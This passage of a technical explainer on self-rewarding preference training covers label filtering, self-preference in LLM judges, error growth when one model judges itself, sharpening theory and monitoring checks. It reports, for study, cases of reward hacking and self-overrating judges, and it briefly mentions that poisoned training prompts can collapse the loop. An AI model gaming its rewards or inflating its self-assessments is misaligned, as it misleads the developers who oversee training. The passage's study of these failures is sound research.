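A minimum score gap can accept pairs in which even the chosen answer is bad. If the minimum is three points, a 4 paired with a 1 qualifies just as a 10 paired with a 7 does, although it would train the model towards a bad answer. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, even when the gap stayed the same. Changing the quality of the rejected answers while keeping the chosen ones fixed made little difference. They conclude that a wide gap helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen answer. The result from Xiao and colleagues adds the condition that the rejected answer must still be clearly worse.

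In *ChatGLM-Math*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. A critic made from the same model scored its solutions using a reference answer. The chosen solution had to score above one threshold, generally 70% of full marks, and the rejected solution below another. When several pairs qualified, the researchers used the one with the largest difference in score. Problems that the model always or never solved produced no pair.

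Recent projects use variations on this. For safety prompts, LLM-jp-4 requires a top score above 3 out of 5 and a gap of at least 1. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small models to transcribe documents, requires a wider gap when the better answer scores lower. The gap must be at least 200 points if the better answer scores 900 or more, and at least 400 if it scores between 800 and 900.

A minimum score works only if the judge uses the whole scale. A minimum of 4 would have excluded very little once the judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* was giving nearly full marks on average. A minimum score also changes the mix of prompts by removing the hardest ones, where every answer scores too low.

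### Keeping pairs on which two scorers agree

A model trained with DPO can score answers in two ways, by judging them when prompted and through its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods over three rounds of self-rewarding training with Mistral-7B. On new pairs, the methods disagreed about which answer was better 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

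This is worse than it may sound. If the two scorers are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share of pairs equal to

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2a-1)(2b-1).$$

The share is one half only if at least one scorer is no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the labels from earlier rounds were inaccurate, or that the model's judging had not improved as hoped.

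One remedy is to train only on the pairs where both scorers agree. The same arithmetic gives the accuracy of those labels.

| First scorer | Second scorer | Pairs kept | Accuracy of kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 70% | 60% | 54% | 78% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

If the second scorer is only guessing, the filter discards half the data without making the remaining labels more accurate. The filter also helps less when the scorers make the same errors. Two scorers that are each right 70% of the time, but wrong on the same pairs, would agree on everything, and the labels would still be only 70% accurate. Some shared errors are likely because both scores come from one model.

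Zhou and colleagues try to improve the scorers as well as filter with them:

1. They pick two of the model's four answers to each prompt at random and leave the pair unlabelled.
2. At each training step, the current model compares the answers under four judging prompts (two wordings, each with the answers in both orders). They average the results and also compute the implicit reward, with a penalty for length.
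3. When one of the two scorers is confident, an extra loss term pushes the other towards its verdict.
4. DPO trains the model only on the pairs where both scorers now prefer the same answer.

They report a 14% improvement in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and more accurate judging. But training two scorers to agree makes their agreement weaker evidence that a label is right. If both initially score confident-sounding answers too highly, for example, the extra loss term will strengthen that shared error.

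A second score is more useful if the judge giving it can't see something that may have biased the first. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) uses one score from a judge that sees a criterion and a blind score from a judge that does not. If answers that meet the criterion get clearly higher blind scores than answers that don't, the criterion probably matters for that prompt. The method measures this as the difference between the two groups' average blind scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation. With only a few coarse scores, that standard deviation can be almost zero, which makes a trivial difference look very large.

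### When the rejected answer is correct

The lowest-scoring answer can be free of mistakes. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, four sampled answers will all be correct 41% of the time. Any pair of those answers differs only in things like detail, wording and length, yet DPO still lowers the probability of one correct answer relative to the other.

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) measured how often rejected answers were factually correct in a related setting. They taught a model new facts by training it further on synthetic text, then built pairs from questions about those facts. The chosen answer was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own. GPT-5 mini, used as an external judge, rated about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct on QuALITY, a test of long stories, and 85% on AToKE, a test of facts that change over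 time.

Discarding the pairs with correct rejected answers does not solve the problem, because in the remaining pairs the reference answer still differs from the model's answer in style as well as in fact, and the style difference always favors the reference. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead keep the pairs that differ only in style and swap their labels, so that these pairs train the model away from the reference style.

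The weight of the swapped pairs follows from a simple balance. Let $p$ be the share of pairs with a real factual difference, and assume the style difference is the same in every pair. The factual pairs push towards the reference style with a total strength proportional to $p$, and the swapped pairs push against it with a strength proportional to $w(1-p)$. The two cancel when

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

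For QuALITY, $p$ is about 0.33 and each swapped pair gets about half the weight of a factual one. For AToKE, $p$ is 0.148 and the weight is 0.17. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only on average over the dataset. The researchers also add a penalty when a correct rejected answer becomes less probable than under the reference model.

The table shows accuracy on the two tests. The QuALITY figures for DPO and style-debiased DPO are from the best saved copy of each model.

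| Training after the model learned the facts | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

Tuning ordinary DPO and discarding pairs whose rejected answer was correct raised QuALITY accuracy to only 56.5%. A method that corrects for length alone reached 57.3%, so length was only part of the problem. Style-debiased DPO averaged 58.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The AToKE gain is much larger but comes from a single run.

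The method suits these pairs because every chosen answer follows the same template. Two samples from one model don't differ in style in a fixed way, so the balance would be less exact. A model judging its own answers would also have to recognise correct answers it had just ranked lowest. For self-made pairs, measuring how many rejected answers are correct is more useful than the method. If most are correct, a developer who wants to improve accuracy needs harder questions or a different way of pairing answers.

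Pairs of equally good answers, or ties, can also be useful for training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) add ties to the training data so that the model relies less on irrelevant features. If each answer in a tie is labelled as preferred equally often, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin between their implicit rewards is zero, so training pulls the rewards together. They found that the most useful ties were often those with large margins, where the model strongly prefers one of two equally good answers. Selecting these ties had a similar effect to random selection but required fewer ties. The self-rewarding procedure discards ties. Using them would first require checking that the answers are equally good, because a self-critic may give the same score to answers of different quality.

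### Whether elaborate selection is worth its cost

In active selection, the judge labels only the pairs predicted to teach the model most. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares this with random selection in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new answers as it trains. The active method first picked the prompts the model was most uncertain about, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Both methods had the same number of labels.

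The researchers tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The external judges ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selecting, labelling and training took about 20 times as long. However, one 2-billion-parameter model sometimes lost much of its general ability under random selection but not under active selection. The study covers only one active method, so another might do better.

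Active selection makes most sense when labels are expensive, as human labels are. A self-label takes only compute, and a developer could run about 20 cycles with random selection in the time one active cycle takes.

Even choosing the top-scoring answer can work worse than pairing answers at random when the judge is poor. *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (2026) trained a model to outline regions in medical images and scored it by how well its outlines overlapped the correct ones. With a weak judge, random pairs gave an average overlap of 0.594 late in training, compared with 0.503 for pairs that set the top-ranked outline against the starting model's. The judge also labelled the random pairs, but they depended less on its top-ranked outline being right.

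The length rule, a minimum score gap and the removal of duplicates are simple rules that take almost no extra compute once the answers have been scored, so each is worth trying when a check of the data shows the fault it corrects. A more elaborate method should first outperform random pairs given the same total compute.

### Checking a batch before training

- Hide the labels on 100 pairs and have a person pick the better answers. Agreement of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 points, which is precise enough to expose labels close to chance, such as the 51% that Zeng and colleagues found, or labels that a bug has reversed.
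- Remove duplicates, unfinished answers and answers in the wrong format. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to check actions on a screen, also required one right and one wrong answer for each input, and ended up with 559 pairs from 880 inputs.
- Compare the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, and count how often the chosen one is longer.
- Train a simple classifier to guess the labels from headings, bold text and other style features. If it does much better than 50% on pairs it has not seen, the model can learn the same shortcut.
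- Plot the scores and the gaps. Scores bunched at the top of the scale, or gaps no larger than the judge's noise, mean that many labels are close to arbitrary.
- Check the facts in a sample of rejected answers and count how many are correct.
- Look at the answers that the model finds least probable. *P²-DPO* (2026) started with 5,733 self-generated pairs and dropped those with very improbable text. It also dropped pairs in which the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities fell outside the middle 95%.
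- Compare the remaining prompts with the original set. If the filters have removed most of the maths questions, for example, lower the thresholds for maths or add more questions of suitable difficulty.

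## How wrong self-labels arise and grow over repeated rounds

A developer can estimate how many labels are wrong by checking 100 pairs by hand, but the harm these errors do depends on what caused them. A consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, does more harm than random mistakes because the model learns the bias and applies it when judging pairs in the next round.

### Whether models favour their own answers

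Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers above those of other models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured it in eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the online platform OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the answers in random order and the models' names hidden.

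Counting how often a model ranks its own answer first proves little, because that answer may be the best. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also put it first by a wide margin. The researchers therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} \;-\; r_{jqj}.$$

Here $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, and $J$ is the number of judges. If the other seven judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, $D$ is 2. The table gives the average for four of the models.

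| Judge | Competing answers it ranked below its own | Places by which it ranked its own answer above the outside judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Correcting for the order of the answers left this figure unchanged, so position bias does not explain it. Knowing who wrote each answer does not explain it either, because the average fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions, when the researchers revealed which model had written each one.

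This measure cannot distinguish a judge's preference for its own style from a difference of medical opinion. A judge that rates one drug as the right treatment will give high ranks to answers that recommend it, whoever wrote them, and its own answer will usually be among them. Ansari and colleagues' physician review of the answers was unfinished, so nobody yet knows which judges were right when they disagreed.

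Other studies have tried to check whether a model's preference for its own answers is deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgements that stand in for their actual quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with known answers. It found that stronger models favour themselves more, and that much of this preference is deserved. Undeserved preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had itself answered badly.

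That finding could also arise without self-preference, because a model that cannot solve a problem may be unable to judge anyone's solution to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by giving each judge two comparisons on questions it had got wrong. In one, the judge chose between its own wrong answer and a right one. In the other, another model's wrong answer replaced its own. (On open-ended tasks, they used worse and better answers instead.) They counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own answer compared with the other model's.

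On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 52.8% and other models' wrong answers about 42.5%, so only 10.3 points were self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, although larger Qwen models still showed a clear excess. Similarly, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that apparent self-preference in more recent judges disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences. The judges' raw scores had ranged from clearly favouring their own work to clearly favouring other models' work.

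Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining self-preference. One hypothesis is that a judge favours familiar text, meaning text to which it assigns a high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even among the most familiar answers, and more of it when a judge recognised an answer as its own.

### Mistakes that author and judge share

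This debate matters less for self-labels than it seems to. Both answers in a self-made pair usually come from the same model, so a bonus that the model gives to all its own work cancels out. A preference for familiar text would not cancel out, because some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others. The errors that Roytburg and colleagues subtract as inability don't cancel out either, and a wrong label does the same damage whether the judge favoured its own text or couldn't tell which answer was right.

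Their uncorrected figures are therefore more useful here. The table shows how much probability judges assigned to their own wrong answers on MMLU when the alternative was right.

| Judge | Wrong answers tested | Average probability given to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 210 | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 145 | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 109 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 65.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 173 | 53.9% |
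| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 67.6% |

The better models made fewer mistakes but were worse at spotting the ones they made. One would expect this if a stronger model's remaining errors are mostly false beliefs rather than slips, which a second look can catch. Averaging several scores, as Yuan and colleagues do, reduces noise in the judgments but does not correct false beliefs.

Having the judge reason before giving its verdict may reduce some of these errors. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that this reduced undeserved self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results after applying their control, and their Qwen judges favoured their own answers more when they reasoned first.

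### Labels that are too certain

If both answers in a pair are equally good, a judge that must name a winner will decide by something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. If the order is randomised, those labels are right half the time. A judge that decides by position in 20% of pairs and is right in 80% of the others would be right in 74% overall.

DPO makes this worse by treating every label as certain. Suppose that labels of a certain kind are right with probability $q$. The average loss for a pair with margin $m$ is

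$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = q$, or $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A label that is 90% reliable justifies a margin of about 2.2, and one that is 55% reliable justifies only 0.2. But ordinary DPO sees a single label for each pair, and its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With enough training, the model can learn an arbitrary choice between two good answers as firmly as a choice between a right answer and a wrong one.

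### How errors grow when one model does both jobs

Training a model on answers also changes how it judges, because the same weights do both jobs. For a small update with learning rate $\eta$, the effect on judging is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{judge}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{judge}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{answer}}.$$

$L_{\text{judge}}$ measures how badly the model judges, and $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the loss on the preference pairs. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and learning to answer also improves the judging. Yuan and colleagues reported this side effect. If enough wrong labels make the answer gradient point against the judging gradient, each step makes the model a worse judge, and it then labels the next round.

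This analysis comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, who also measured the extent of the damage over three rounds of self-rewarding training on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main task was safety, which meant refusing harmful requests and keeping dangerous information out of other answers. Each model wrote five answers to each prompt and judged them itself. The researchers used GPT-5 as an external judge only for measurement.

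The researchers tracked two figures. One is the share of the model's answers that GPT-5 rated safe. The other, which they call self-reward fidelity, is the agreement between the model's own scores and GPT-5's on answers from the model's current state:

$$\mathrm{SRF} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\,\big],$$

where $o$ is GPT-5's score and $r$ is the model's, both between 0 and 1. With safe-or-unsafe verdicts, this is simply the share of answers on which the two judges agree.

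On ordinary prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement rose from 84.8% to 91.1%, and its share of safe answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. Llama-3.2-3B's agreement started at only 71.8% and fell to 44.4%. Its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, although nobody had tampered with its prompts or labels. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters improved under the same procedure, so small size alone does not explain the collapse.

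To test whether agreement matters in itself, the researchers changed only the first-round labels for Llama-3.1-8B. In some runs, they flipped a random share of the labels that matched GPT-5's, which lowered the initial agreement. In others, they corrected some of the labels that didn't match.

They then continued each run in two ways. In one, the updated model judged the next round's answers, as usual. In the other, a frozen copy of the original model did all the judging while the answering model kept training. Both versions shared the same first update, so any later difference came from letting the judge change. The table shows changes in the share of safe answers, in percentage points. The first-update figures are the total change minus the later change.

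| Correct labels flipped | Initial agreement | First update | Next two rounds, model judges itself | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

With no labels flipped, the model gained 2.3 points over three rounds. At 80.6% agreement it gained 0.3, and at 72.1% it lost 13.3. Improvement turned into decline somewhere between about 85% and 72%. Within that range, the corrupted labels did little direct harm. Nearly all the loss came later, when the model judged its own answers after the bad labels had altered its weights.

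The 10% row is the most worrying for a developer. The answers improved after the first update, so a test of answer quality would have looked like a success. The loop then lost 7.2 points, and only a check of the model's judging could have warned of the loss.

The threshold varies by model. Llama-3.2-3B stopped improving reliably when its initial agreement was about 75% to 77%, and it declined steadily when initial agreement was 71.8% (its level without interference) or lower. It could improve for a round or two when the researchers corrected at least 30% of its wrong labels. The task also matters. When the models were trained on general-knowledge questions with ordinary prompts, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.6%, while the Llama models' agreement with GPT-5 deteriorated.

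Agreement also needs to be compared with a baseline, which the paper does not emphasise. GPT-5 rated 89.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's initial answers safe, so a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with GPT-5 89.9% of the time. That is more often than the model did, even though such a judge could not rank any two answers. On a task where half the answers are good, a judge that called every answer good would be right only 50% of the time, so 85% agreement would be stronger evidence that the model can tell good answers from bad ones.

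Random flips are also a mild kind of error. Real mistakes tend to be biased in the same direction, so a given level of agreement might be more harmful in practice than in this experiment. The researchers caution that their point estimates don't establish statistical significance, though a gap of 12.7 points between the two versions is hard to attribute to chance.

Freezing the judge is the simplest protection, and it reduced performance only slightly here. With unaltered labels and prompts, Llama-3.1-8B reached about 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% when it judged itself. But a frozen judge can't improve, and improving the judge was Yuan and colleagues' main reason for using self-labels.

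Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise. At the start of each round, they find the directions in which a change of weights would most directly alter the model's verdicts on 16 fixed answers. They then remove half of each training update's movement in those directions:

$$\hat g = g - \alpha\, QQ^{\top} g, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

Here $g$ is the update and the columns of $Q$ span the sensitive directions. With this change, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% safe answers instead of 45.4%, still below its starting point of 88.6%. The three stable models finished 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with the change than without it. The method slows both harmful and useful changes in judging because it has no way to separate them.

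The researchers also showed that someone who controls only the training prompts can make the loop collapse, which is a reason to be careful with prompts from unknown sources.

A judge that is updated along with the model does not always get worse. In *J-Zero* (2026), such a judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of preference judgements, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. The judge was already very accurate at the start, which fits the pattern in Zhu and colleagues' results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends updating the judge with the model, but warns that both can end up relying on the same shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them.

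### When the two answers become alike

A loop can also stop improving the model without making it worse. As a model improves, its worst answers improve too, and eventually the chosen and rejected answers are hard to tell apart. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs that Llama-3.1-8B made over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

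The DPO gradient for a pair contains the difference

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

If the two answers were identical, the push towards one would cancel the push away from the other. The researchers prove that, under a smoothness assumption, the size of the difference between the two pushes is at most $C\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two answers. The gradient therefore shrinks towards zero as the representations converge.

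However, $C$ depends on the pair and may be large. When two answers say the same thing in different words, DPO still has different tokens to make more or less likely. A shrinking quality gap can therefore also stall training by leaving the gradient a reasonable size but pointing it in an arbitrary direction.

A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 57% of the groups of eight answers were all correct or all wrong, and the model learned almost nothing from those groups, even with a better judge.

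Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the two answers apart by taking them from different stages of training. A round has five steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of all 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
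4. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model scores. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO starts again from the current model, using the improved pairs, and the result goes into the next round.

Each round of the researchers' method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The table gives the best length-corrected win rates of Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval 2.

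| Method | Rounds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | None | 8.7% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.9% |
| Rejected answers from the initial model allowed | 4 | 25.7% |
| Full method, with the future model | 2 | 27.9% |

Taking the rejected answers from the initial model accounted for 5.8 of the 8.0 points of improvement over ordinary self-rewarding. This is also the easy part to implement, because a developer only needs to keep the initial model and sample from it.

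The researchers' gradient analysis does not cover one weakness of the remedy. If most rejected answers come from the initial model and all chosen ones from later models, any habit the model has picked up since the start predicts which answer was chosen. Curci and colleagues found the same problem in pairs from a larger and a smaller model. Self-preference also matters again, because the current model compares its own answers with those of an earlier version. Answers on AlpacaEval were indeed longer on average under the full method, at 2,063 characters against 1,882, although the length-corrected win rate adjusts for this.

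The method also depends on the model's judging working at least a little, and the researchers acknowledge that it would fail if ordinary self-rewarding brought no improvement at all. Both their method and ordinary self-rewarding did better when an external judge with 13 billion parameters replaced the model as its own judge.

### Weighting labels by agreement between rounds

CREAM addresses overconfident labels by checking whether the model from the previous round ranks the answers the same way. If the two versions rank a pair differently, the answers are probably close in quality, and training should not strongly favor either one.

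Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, sample five answers to each prompt and rank them by implicit reward under both the current model and the previous one. Five answers make ten pairs. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The researchers convert it to a number between 0 and 1 and average it over all prompts:

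$$C = \text{average of } \frac{\tau + 1}{2}.$$

If the rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs for every prompt, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8. The training loss is then a mixture of ordinary DPO and DPO with the labels swapped:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w).$$

This has the same form as the average loss for a label that is right with probability $q$, with $C$ in place of $q$. At $C$ = 0.8, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so training does not push the margin beyond that. At $C$ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so the model learns no preference.

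The researchers tested this on Llama-3 and Llama-2 models with about 7 billion parameters, using prompts from five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on those tests after each of two rounds of preference training.

| Labels and weighting | Llama-3, rounds 1 and 2 | Llama-2, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Self-labels, full weight | 81.0%, 80.7% | 48.0%, 40.1% |
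| Self-labels, constant chosen by hand | 80.9%, 81.3% | 48.2%, 50.0% |
| Self-labels, CREAM | 81.7%, 83.4% | 48.8%, 50.5% |
| External reward model and correct answers | 83.1%, 82.1% | 58.9%, 59.4% |

Llama-2 lost more than nine points without CREAM and gained about one with it, compared with a gain of ten from external labels. CREAM mostly prevented damage to Llama-2, and a constant weight did so nearly as well. Much of the benefit for this model evidently comes from treating every label as less certain, whatever the exact weight.

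This makes sense because $C$ is an average over all prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same weight, whether the two models disagree on it or agree completely. The argument for CREAM supports giving each prompt its own weight, but the published procedure does not do this.

The larger difficulty is that the two versions of the model can agree on a wrong order. In ordinary self-rewarding with Llama-3, $C$ was only 0.39 after the first round, so the two versions put most pairs in opposite orders. With CREAM, $C$ was 0.73 after the first round and 0.92 after the second, but the models' ranking accuracy stayed at or below 70%. A weight of 0.92 justifies a margin of about 2.4, whereas 70% accuracy justifies only 0.85. Errors that both versions share raise agreement without raising accuracy, as with Zhou and colleagues' two scorers.

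Zhu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On ordinary prompts, 88.6% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers were safe before the first round. After three rounds, this fell to 56.4% with CREAM and 45.4% without it.

### What theory guarantees

Given these failures, a paper that proves self-rewarding works deserves a close look at what it means by "works". Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a simplified loop in which the model writes no critique. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already assigns to it:

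$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

In each round, a version of the DPO loss trains the new model so that differences in implicit reward match differences in this reward. If the match is perfect, then $\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$ equals $\log\pi_t(y \mid x)$ plus a constant, and solving for the new model gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

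This has the same effect on whole answers as lowering the temperature. Probable answers become more probable, and their order never changes.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives three answers with the probabilities in the "Start" column. If β is 0.1, each round raises those probabilities to the power of 11.

| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
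| Sydney | 40% | 80.9% | More than 99.9% |
| Canberra | 35% | 18.6% | Less than 0.1% |
| Melbourne | 25% | 0.5% | Less than 0.1% |

After two rounds, the model is almost certain of the wrong answer, Sydney. If the starting probabilities of Sydney and Canberra had been swapped, the same two rounds would have made it almost certain of the right answer.

The guarantee concerns this kind of certainty. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the model's own most probable answer after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer a probability of no more than $1-\delta$:

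$$\Pr\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $A = 1/\sqrt{c}$, and $B_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$. The conditions below define $c$ and $\gamma$.

The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the average reciprocal of the initial model's probability for its top answer, so it is large for a model that spreads its probability widely. Its influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably overcome a large $\kappa_0$ in one round, which is why they argue for repeating the process.

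The theorem rests on several conditions:

- The family of models under consideration contains the ideal solution to the training objective.
- In every round and for every prompt, the top answer has a probability of at least $c$.
- The top answer always beats the runner-up by a log-probability of at least $\gamma$.
- β is small, on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ or less.

The condition on $c$ is hard to meet for long answers. If a model gives each token of its top answer a probability of 90%, an answer of 100 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. With 10,000 pairs per round and $\gamma\delta$ equal to 1, the part of the bound that comes from $A$, which further rounds do not reduce, is then about 1.9. This makes the bound uninformative, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The theorem is more relevant to short answers, or to models that already give each token of their top answer a probability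 close to 1.

The bound doesn't refer to a correct answer. Fu and colleagues describe the outcome as internal consistency, and they say the early rounds don't aim to fit any external preference. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the collapse of Llama-3.2-3B. The theorem also covers a different procedure from that of Yuan and colleagues, whose critic writes a judgement instead of reading off a probability.

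Researchers call this process sharpening, and Fu and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues with proposing it as a key driver of self-improvement. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples, more often than any other answer, sharpening can improve its accuracy by making it give that answer nearly every time. Sharpening can also help a model that always picks the most probable next token, because this strategy is certain to find the most probable complete answer only if that answer's probability is above 50%.

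A written critique can do somewhat more than sharpen probabilities. A model that usually names Sydney as Australia's capital might still judge "Canberra" correct when asked to check. Training on that verdict would then improve its answers using information it already contained. But if the model neither produces the right answer nor identifies it as correct, ranking its own samples won't supply it. New knowledge has to come from outside, through human labels, a reference answer, a search tool or a program that tests the result.

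### Warning signs and when to stop

The most direct check is to repeat Zhu and colleagues' measurement after every round. A developer samples new answers from the current model, has the model score them, and compares the scores with labels from people or a stronger model. The answers must be new because the model can remain accurate on an old test set while misjudging the kinds of answers it has since learned to write.

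Thirty-two labels are enough to notice a collapse, but noticing a drop of five points takes a few hundred. For Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds, estimates from 32 labelled answers averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and the true figure was 91.1%. With 256 labels, the standard deviation was 1.1 points. Independent samples would normally have standard deviations of about 5.0 and 1.8 points, so it is safer to plan for those. The developer should also report how often a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would agree with the outside labels.

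If a model's scores for its own outputs rise but no other measure improves, that is a warning sign. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained a model to write programs and to judge them, using one shared set of added weights. In one version, the model solved a larger share of its training problems while its score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, fell. The average length of the text it trained on also fell, from 185 tokens to 86. The paper cites a study of self-improving agents in which, in 73.8% of attempts to optimise code for graphics processors, the reward rose without any gain on held-out tests.

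On tasks with known answers, the average score can be compared directly with the model's true accuracy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* made this comparison for all 25,600 answers in each training run. The average reward from its judge never exceeded the true accuracy, even as the answers changed. If the average self-score in a self-rewarding loop rises above the true accuracy, the model has started to overrate its answers.

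A rise in the average score can come from better answers or from a more lenient judge. To tell which, a developer can keep a few hundred answers from the start of training and have each new version of the model score them again. Because the answers are the same, any change in their scores comes from the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends tracking consistency in this way, because a model's interpretation of a criterion can drift even when the criterion's wording stays the same. It also suggests anchoring the scores to a fixed, capable judge or to human labels.

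If agreement with outside labels falls, the developer should discard the latest round even if the answers look better, since Llama-3.1-8B's answers also improved just before they declined. Training can resume from the previous copy of the model with a frozen judge or with outside labels for part of the data. If agreement holds but the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrinks to the level of the judge's noise, harder prompts or rejected answers from an earlier model may help the model improve again. If neither change helps, further rounds will mostly train on noise.

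A small decline in evaluation scores is reason enough to pause before the next round. In the CREAM experiments, Llama-2 lost 1.4 points in its first round of self-labelled training, which could have looked like chance, and then 7.9 in the second. A developer can repeat the evaluation on fresh questions, which takes far less compute than another round of sampling, judging and training.

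## How to test whether general ability has been kept

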